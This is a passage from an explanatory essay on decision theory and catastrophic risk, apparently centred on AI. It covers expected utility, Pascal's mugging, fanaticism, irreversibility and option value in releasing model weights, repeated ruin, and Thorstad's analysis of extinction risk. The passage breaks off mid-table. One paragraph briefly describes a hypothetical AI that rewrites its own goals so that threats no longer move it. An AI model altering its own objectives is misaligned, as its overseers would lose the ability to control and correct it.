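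The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a similar argument about individuals, who live only once and don't have time for many unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different, because countless people make them and the results add up across everyone. That is a good reply for losses that fall separately, such as car crashes, but not for a worldwide catastrophe, which ends everyone's series of gambles at once.

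Decision theorists have another justification, which needs no long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It has four axioms about a person's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
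- Transitivity: if the person ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then the person ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if no deaths is better than one death, and one death is better than a million, then some small chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same other outcome to two gambles doesn't change which is better.

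Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. This applies even to one-time choices.

But the theorem supports averaging utility, not deaths. Someone who thinks a million deaths in one disaster are ten million times as bad as one death can satisfy every axiom and still prefer A to B. The axioms lead to "probability times number of deaths" only if each additional death is equally bad. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad violates the continuity axiom, because they would consider any nonzero chance of extinction, however small, worse than one death.

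People also break the independence axiom in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to these amounts makes both choices maximize expected utility.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

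In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands €10 and threatens to kill a quadrillion people somewhere in the universe if the victim refuses. The victim thinks there is only a 1 in a trillion chance that the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is still 1,000 deaths, so under the formula the victim should pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009 as a version of Pascal's wager without infinite rewards.

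*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an imaginary AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone could extort resources from the system by threatening to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale, so the system might want to change its own goals so that such threats no longer worked.

The victim could reply that larger threats are less believable. This solves the problem only if the probability the victim assigns to a threat falls at least as fast as the threat grows, and a mugger can easily make the threat ten times larger.

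Pascal's mugging depends on an extremely small probability. The persuasion tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction by AI were far larger, and similar to risks that people routinely insure against. The objection is stronger against a claim that one donation or one safeguard would reduce the risk by a trillionth.

Refusing to pay the mugger also leads to problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the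 person almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of choices involving tiny probabilities and very large stakes has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must reject transitivity, so that each option in a series can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

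A person who measures harm by expected deaths, with no limit on the number, must prefer 10 certain deaths to a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a large enough number of deaths. If only people alive today count, the limit is about 8 billion deaths, so a chance of less than 1 in 800 million could never outweigh 10 certain deaths. That limit disappears if everyone who might live in the future also counts.

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, under the name "fanaticism". In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems absurd, but doesn't trust this intuition, because the same intuitions lead people to ignore a 1% chance. This is only a partial answer, because people can learn from experience that a 1% chance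 matters, since such events happen to them or their neighbours, but nobody has experience of a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

Wilkinson's other arguments are about what the alternatives imply. Beckstead and Thomas give an example. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A change to the design would save 10,000 lives instead, except in 1% of the cases where the machine would have worked, when it would save 999. That is clearly an improvement. The designers can repeat it, each time saving ten times as many lives in the good case and one fewer in the bad case. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, so it must deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

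### The price of each remedy

Three common ways to resist the mugger are to limit how bad any outcome can be, to ignore chances below a cut-off, and to give different weights to good and bad outcomes. The table shows how bad A, B and the mugger's threat are under each rule, in equivalent certain deaths.

| Rule | System A | System B | Mugger's threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
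| Badness limited to 1 billion deaths | 10 | 9.99 | 0.001 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |

In the second row, d deaths count as d / (1 + d / 1 billion), so each further death counts for a little less. However many deaths the mugger threatens, the threat never counts for more than a thousandth of a death. But this rule makes people's judgements depend on events that have nothing to do with their choice. If astronomers learned that 9 billion people had died in another galaxy, System A's 10 deaths a year would count for only about a tenth of one death. Wilkinson makes the same objection with deaths in ancient Egypt. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this kind of argument closely, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it against Russell's objections.

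A limit also makes B slightly less bad than A, whereas Farmer and other reactor engineers wanted B to count as worse. Someone who agrees with the engineers and also wants to resist the mugger needs a scale on which each additional death counts for more as a disaster grows and then, beyond some size, for less. It is hard to justify such a scale except as a way to get both results.

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small chances. The main problem with this rule is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely people describe it. An analyst could divide a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster into 100 scenarios that differ only in place and date, and then ignore every one of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends except to break ties. Redescribing outcomes doesn't change the repaired rule's results,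 but like value at risk, it largely ignores losses beyond a cutoff. If the cutoff were 1 in 10,000, a disaster with a 1 in 9,000 chance would count in full, and one with a 1 in 11,000 chance would count for almost nothing. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that views which dismiss long shots also tend to undermine ordinary precautions, such as fastening a seat belt or building safer reactors.

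The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is meant for people who care more about what happens in the worse cases. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of getting the second outcome or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and each death counts as −1, System B's worst outcome is −1,000,000, and the chance of avoiding it is 0.99999. B's value is −1,000,000 + 0.99999² × 1,000,000, or about −20. B is therefore twice as bad as A, although each death counts the same. The same r also fits both popular choices in Allais's puzzle if utility is the square root of the money.

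But the mugging still works under this theory. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory is still reckless unless utility has a limit. For losses, caution makes the problem worse, and a person who uses p² should be willing to pay the mugger twice as much.

Theories that allow people to break the independence axiom also have problems. In Allais's puzzle, both pairs of gambles include an 11% chance of facing the same smaller choice between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. A person with the popular preferences plans to take the certain $1 million in one case and gamble in the other. If the smaller choice comes up and they judge it on its merits alone, they will abandon one of those plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about such theories. Critics also object that the theories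 can lead people to turn down free information.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes to replace averages with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every possible outcome, its chance of doing at least that well is no lower, and for some outcome it is higher. Almost everyone accepts that a dominated option is worse. However, the risk curves of A and B cross, so neither system dominates the other, and dominance alone permits either choice.

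## Irreversible losses

Neither the averages nor the risk curves of Systems A and B show whether people could recover from the harm. Suppose two cyberattacks each cost a hospital €10 million in the first year. After one, the staff restore the patients' records from backups. After the other, the records are gone, and doctors must treat patients without them for decades. An analyst who counts only first-year costs will rate both attacks as equally severe.

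### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Because time runs only one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a country delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil when they otherwise would have. The word is useful only if it means something narrower, and it has at least three such meanings:

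- A loss that nobody can undo. A dead person stays dead, and an extinct species is probably lost for ever.
- A loss that people could undo only at great cost. They can often restore a felled forest if they have enough time and money.
- A loss that ends all later chances. A gambler who has lost everything can't win it back, because there is nothing left to bet.

Whether a loss is irreversible can depend on who suffers it. System B's disaster would be irreversible for the million people it killed, but the survivors could still switch the system off. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to try again.

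Sunstein doubts that there is a sharp line between reversible and irreversible harm, because the practical question is usually how much the harm would cost to reverse. Permanence alone is also a poor reason for precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but doesn't call for special precautions. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial harm serious. Similarly, someone who asks an American court to stop a project before trial must show that the harm would be irreparable, but that isn't enough by itself.

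Some losses are also permanent in the sense that nothing else makes up for them. People value a species of tiger differently from a sum of money, and no payment replaces it. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, which means they are different in kind but not necessarily infinitely bad. The concept describes well what people mind about extinction, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on preventing it. Putting a price on privacy raises the same problem.

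### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact reason to treat irreversible choices differently. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it now, they can't act on anything they later learn about its value. The paper concludes that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to allow for the options it destroys.

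Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, because they calculate as if the choice had to be made now or never. This is true even of planners who are neutral about risk, meaning they care only about the average result.

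Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy published weights and run the model, so the developer can't recall them. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing now brings a gain of 100 units. If it is dangerous, publishing brings a loss of 600. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 80, because people do without the model in the meantime.

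| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +100 | −600 | +30 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish | +80 | −600 | +12 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if safe | +80 | 0 | +72 |

Waiting and learning the truth is worth more than twice as much as publishing now, the option a developer would choose after comparing only the first two rows. Economists call the difference between the last two rows, 72 − 12 = 60, the quasi-option value, meaning the value of learning while the choice is still open. Here it equals the 10% chance of avoiding a loss multiplied by the size of that loss, 600.

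The quasi-option value of 60 is larger than the net benefit of waiting, which is 72 − 30 = 42, because the delay itself loses 30 − 12 = 18. Quoting 60 as the benefit of waiting would overstate it by almost half. The net benefit corresponds to a different measure, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two measures.

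The result depends on the developer learning something during the delay. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Suppose a year of tests had only a 20% chance of exposing a dangerous model. Waiting would then average 72 − 0.8 × 60 = 24, less than the 30 from publishing immediately. In this example, the tests need at least a 30% chance of exposing the danger to justify the delay, even if they never flag a safe model as dangerous.

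The case for waiting also depends on the weights being impossible to recall. If the developer kept the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. If that limited the loss to 50, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting to learn the truth.

Many real decisions include options between publishing and not publishing, such as releasing a weaker version first. Economists have found that the case for caution doesn't always carry over to these choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

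In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitment. The reports are slow and expensive, but Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, regards that expense as the price of being able to choose differently after learning more. Sunstein's general rule is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. A second rule, for catastrophes, calls for special precautions against the worst case. The two rules can apply separately, because a society might recover from a terrible earthquake but could never bring back an obscure species of beetle.

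### Repeated exposure to ruin

A small chance of an irrecoverable loss becomes important when people face it repeatedly. If the chance of ruin is 1% each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An insurer whose premiums only equal its expected claims is eventually ruined for the same reason.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Average time until ruin |
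|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10,000 years |

Looking at one year at a time can lead people to accept a series of bets that they would reject as a whole. Imagine a society whose members enjoy 100 units of well-being a year. A new technology would raise this to 102 but carries a 1% yearly chance of destroying the society. For a single year the bet looks good, since 0.99 × 102 is about 101. Over a century, the society can expect a total of about 6,400 units with the technology and 10,000 without it. The expected loss formula gives the right answer here only if the analyst counts the well-being lost in all the years after the society is destroyed, not just in the year it happens.

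Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure safety in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. They argue that people can accept ordinary failures once a system is reliable enough, but an existential catastrophe "cannot be tolerated even once", so adding more nines is worthwhile. Each added nine makes the average time until ruin ten times longer, so they think the returns don't diminish steeply.

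Over one century, the third nine in the table lowers the chance of ruin by 54 percentage points and the fourth by less than 9, so the fourth is worth more than the third only to someone who also counts later centuries. Hendrycks and Mazeika also accept that no real system can reach zero risk, so "not even once" can't be a literal rule for deciding what to allow.

The 63% figure assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. If it is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of ruin within a century falls to about 47%, because the society is fairly safe in half the cases. The yearly chance can also fall when people notice a danger and reduce it, and for AI it could rise as systems become more capable. The table is most useful as a warning that a small yearly risk can add up to a large risk over time.

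### Recovery in AI risk assessment

The Guide 51 definition of risk, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues prefer in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), has no separate term for recovery, so an analyst who uses it has to include the chance of recovery in either the probability or the severity. The simplest way is to measure severity as the total harm until it ends. A blackout that costs €1 billion a day has a severity of €3 billion if engineers restore power in three days and €30 billion if they need a month.

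Hendrycks and Mazeika make recovery a separate factor:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

The equation multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, then divides by the ability to cope. For a chemical plant, a safer chemical reduces the hazard, a remote site reduces exposure, protective clothing reduces vulnerability, and good hospitals nearby improve the ability to cope. The equation is described as notional, with the multiplication signs meaning only that the factors interact, but it is also used to draw a numerical conclusion. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and dividing by zero is said to make the risk "limitlessly great".

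If a risk equation divides by the ability to cope, any chance of an irreversible loss becomes a limitless risk. A one in ten chance of losing control forever would rank the same as a one in a trillion chance, so a developer couldn't use the equation to decide which to deal with first. The division may also count lasting damage twice, if the analyst has already included it in the hazard. The equation works better as a reminder that preparing for recovery can reduce risk, at least where recovery is possible.

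OpenAI uses irreversibility as one of its criteria for deciding which dangers to prepare for. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version of the company's safety rules, lists five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden harm therefore meets the last criterion even if people could repair it afterwards, while a slow harm meets it only if they couldn't. The *Preparedness Framework* puts capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria into "Research Categories", which the company studies further.

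OpenAI may soon change these rules. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met that threshold, but still linked to the 2025 update as its description of the framework.

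The criterion is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't measure how much worse an irremediable harm is than a repairable one. Some harms are also partly repairable. After a cyberattack, a company can fix the flaw and restore its systems, but it can't make stolen secrets confidential again. The gradual erosion of society that Kasirzadeh describes might be irremediable by the end, but a developer would struggle to measure one model's contribution to it, so it could fail the framework's "measurable" test.

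Banks have a more precise way to include recovery. They calculate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the amount outstanding, times the share they would fail to recover. A €1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 60% recovery rate has an expected loss of 0.02 × €1 million × 0.4 = €8,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to AI agents:

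expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

Suppose an agent that makes payments has a 1 in 1,000 chance, on each payment, of a mistake that costs five accounts €10,000 each. The blast radius, meaning how far the harm spreads, is five accounts, and the expected harm is €50 per payment. If the bank notices mistakes quickly and recovers 90% of the money, the expected harm falls to €5. If the money can't be recovered once it leaves, the expected harm stays at €50 however quickly the bank notices.

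Nagaraj and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve system, prove a general version of this result. They show that when harm is irreversible, detecting and reversing mistakes can't replace preventing them, however much a company spends on monitoring. Most of the conclusion follows from the proof's assumption that a review can't intercept the irreversible action. A bank could make this assumption false by holding large payments for an hour while a person checks them. The delay would have a kind of quasi-option value, because the bank could learn something while it could still stop the payment.

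### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If the published model would help doctors, some patients might die during the year the developer spends testing it. Sunstein makes the same point about energy. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase the use of nuclear power, which could also cause irreversible harm, and the money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered, whatever scientists later learn about the climate. A rule that forbade every risk of irreversible harm would forbid both burning fossil fuels and replacing them with reactors.

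This objection is strong against such a rule but weaker against quasi-option value, which already includes the cost of delay. Even if the 20 units lost by waiting in the weights example were all patients' lives, waiting would still be better, as long as the units weigh those lives correctly and the year of tests reveals the truth. But if the model were urgently needed in an epidemic and delay cut the gain from 100 to 20, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the developer should publish now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay can miss such opportunities, and that reversibility and option value are both matters of degree.

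A developer who keeps waiting can also gradually lose the option to publish. If the first year's tests are inconclusive and the gain falls by 20 each year, publishing an untested model would be worth 12 after one year and −6 after two. By then the developer would need better evidence to justify publishing a model that it could reasonably have published at the start.

In climate policy, irreversible losses have been used to argue both for and against cutting emissions early. The judge Richard Posner argued that because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, cutting emissions now preserves the option to stop warming more cheaply later. Others argued that spending on emission cuts is itself irreversible, so governments should spend less until they know more. Sunstein thought there was good reason to believe that the irreversible damage from climate change justified the irreversible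 spending. That judgement depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

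## Lost future value and the ranking of extinction above other harms

Many philosophers who rank human extinction far above other disasters do so because of the people who would never be born. Irreversibility alone does not set extinction apart, since every death is irreversible. These philosophers think an AI system that killed everyone would end about 8 billion lives and prevent a vastly larger number, so an expected loss that counted only the deaths would leave out nearly all of the harm.

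### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much worse than the difference between peace and the smaller war. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one another 80 million, so counted in deaths, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as bad.

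Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that the Earth can support 10 billion people for another billion years, and that the survivors of the smaller war take 1,000 years to rebuild the population. On these assumptions, the smaller war eliminates at most about 10 trillion years of human life. Extinction eliminates 10 billion billion, about a million times as much.

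The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. If they had only an even chance of recovering and would otherwise die out, the smaller war would already destroy half of the future's expected value, and the two steps would be about equally bad.

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" made the future larger still by including people who might live around other stars. The local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. Although this is a reason to develop technology quickly, Bostrom concluded that reducing the chance of extinction matters more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing that chance by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that, for utilitarians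 of this kind, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument has four premises:

1. Future people count as much as people alive now.
2. There may be enormously many of them.
3. People today can lower the chance that those lives never happen.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

In Pettigrew's example, a donation to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it saves 630 years of life on average. The same money given to a fund that reduces extinction risk might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. Multiplied by the length of the possible future, that reduction is worth about 9,000 years of life, far more than the malaria donation. Anyone who rejects fanaticism will object to relying on such a small probability. But the total risk need not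 be tiny, and Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

### Defining an existential catastrophe

Ord's one-in-six estimate covers more than extinction, and people use the term "existential catastrophe" in different senses. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. This definition is too broad, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and because our descendants might evolve into another species without any loss. Greaves therefore narrows it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

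Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to permanent subsistence farming, or a totalitarian government might use advanced technology to rule the world forever. The definition could include these by counting any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But then helping a stranger across a road would count as an existential catastrophe if it changed who met whom and so led to the birth of such a dictator.

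Greaves prefers to measure the loss of expected value, which excludes effects that nobody could have foreseen. "A large fraction" is vague, and Greaves says that 50% and 90% would both be reasonable. With the 50% cut-off, Parfit's smaller war, which would kill 7.92 billion people, would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors had less than about an even chance of recovering.

A further problem is that expected value depends on what people know, so it can fall later than the catastrophe itself. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If they later learn the truth, their expectations for the future will collapse then, although the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves avoids this problem by asking what an event would cause, instead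 of what the news of it would reveal. Learning about the dictatorship doesn't make its rule any more permanent, so the discovery isn't the catastrophe.

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as anything nearly as bad as human extinction, or worse. This definition works only if extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves lists several reasons why people dispute that. Some think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and others think that humanity does so much harm to animals that its early end would be an improvement.

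### People who would never exist

The most common objection to the first premise comes from person-affecting views. On these views, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born aren't worse off than they would have been, because there is nobody to be worse off. The counterfactual account of harm has the same implication. Extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, but the absence of future generations would not make it worse.

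Defenders of the ranking often reply that extinction risk is still a very serious problem. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If that is the risk over a century, it averages 800,000 expected deaths a year, 80,000 times as many as from either System A or System B.

This is a strong reason to spend money on preventing extinction, but it doesn't support the original ranking. If only people now alive count, a 1% chance of killing everyone is as bad as a 2% chance of killing half of humanity, and Parfit's larger war is only about 1% worse than the smaller one. A 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths, would rank among other large dangers such as pandemics, and the best use of a budget would depend on how much each safeguard cost.

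People who accept person-affecting views also have more reason to hurry. Bostrom assumed the average person has about 40 years left to live. Removing a 1% risk of extinction is then worth 0.4 years of life per person, or about five months. If the delay needed to remove that risk slowed medical progress enough to shorten lives by six months on average, the delay would do more harm than good. On the view in "Astronomical Waste", the harm from the same delay would be trivial compared with the benefit of removing the risk.

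People may also care about humanity's survival without counting unborn lives. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to delay extinction are partial: they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A scientist, for example, may want others to continue the work. Such reasons make extinction worse than its death toll alone would, but they don't grow with the number of stars humanity could settle.

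### Thorstad's result

The second premise says that there may be enormously many future people, but the formula needs the expected number, which depends on how long humanity is likely to survive. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model of Ord's. In the model each century of human life has the same value, v, each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is

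v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the extinction risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and if it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose people can halve the risk in this century but can't affect later ones.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century's risk after halving | 10% | 0.05% |
| Increase in the chance of surviving this century | 10 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
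| Value of surviving it, including the expected future | 5 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
| Gain | half a century | half a century |

The gain is the same because two effects cancel exactly. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the future being saved is shorter because the same danger returns in every later century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is therefore worth f × v, whatever the risk.

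One could object that halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 0.1% risk, so we should compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. Thorstad replies that this comparison is worse for people who think the risk is high, because the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

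Half a century of life for 10 billion people is still 500 billion years of life, or about 7 billion lives of 70 years. Thorstad's result leaves large reductions in risk valuable but greatly reduces the value of tiny ones. If every century carries a 20% risk, the fund in Pettigrew's example saves 0.005 years of life on average, or less than two days, instead of 9,000 years. The malaria charity saves 630 years.

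Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century. If people could instead cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be five-ninths of a century.

### The time of perils

The case for ranking extinction above other harms is much stronger if the present is unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present the "time of perils", when people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth an expected 1,000 more centuries, so the gain is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 centuries,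 which is 200 times the gain under a constant risk.

The gain depends on how soon the danger ends and how low the risk is afterwards. The table shows what halving this century's 20% risk is worth, in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
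| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

People have given various reasons to expect the danger to end. Ord hopes that humanity will grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad answers that uniting the larger countries, each with at least 5% of the world's population, would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most 20, far less than the argument needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. In his economic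 model, however, consumption causes the risk, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, because a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best way, although each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

Thorstad doesn't discuss the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that a well-designed superintelligent system could protect humanity from every later danger. If it did, the time of perils might end within decades, and the first column of the table would apply. If each new generation of AI instead brought new dangers, constant risk would be the better model. People who disagree about this could agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe this century and still differ by a factor of hundreds on how much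 that catastrophe would matter.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the argument needs only a reasonable chance that the future will be safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one. Surviving in that case is worth a million centuries, so halving this century's 20% risk would be worth at least 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 centuries. To avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would have to be almost certain that lasting safety is impossible, which seems overconfident. But nearly all of this value depends on the 1%, which is a guess. A 0.01% chance would give 10 centuries, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which figure is right.

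*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk might be lower than Thorstad's critics and supporters usually assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who found both figures equally credible should expect an average of 5,500 years, most of which comes from the 10,000-year estimate.

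### The quality of the future

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom turned the ranking into a rule called maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is easier to apply than the expected loss formula because it doesn't require estimating how good each possible future would be.

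*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this simplification can lead to bad decisions. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but its lasting authoritarian control would make every future century 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the 1% risk of extinction counts.

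The rule would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. A 5% loss of quality would then be rare. Bostrom suggested that this might be roughly true, because good civilisations would tend to improve until they approached the ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might refuse to find out. The future could then be almost anything, depending on what the dictator wanted.

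That seems right, and it matters for AI because decisions about who controls the most capable systems might last as long as the systems do. But nobody knows how to tell whether a law will make the distant future 5% worse. Applying maxipok requires estimating only the probability of catastrophe, though that is also difficult.

### Risk aversion and miserable futures

A long future could also be terrible. Someone who ranks options by expected value can still favor preventing extinction if happy futures are much more likely. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) argues that the possibility of a terrible future reverses this preference for a person who dislikes risk.

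Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures each in years of extremely happy life. The last column uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p¹·⁵, which gives more weight to worse outcomes and less to better ones.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
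| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
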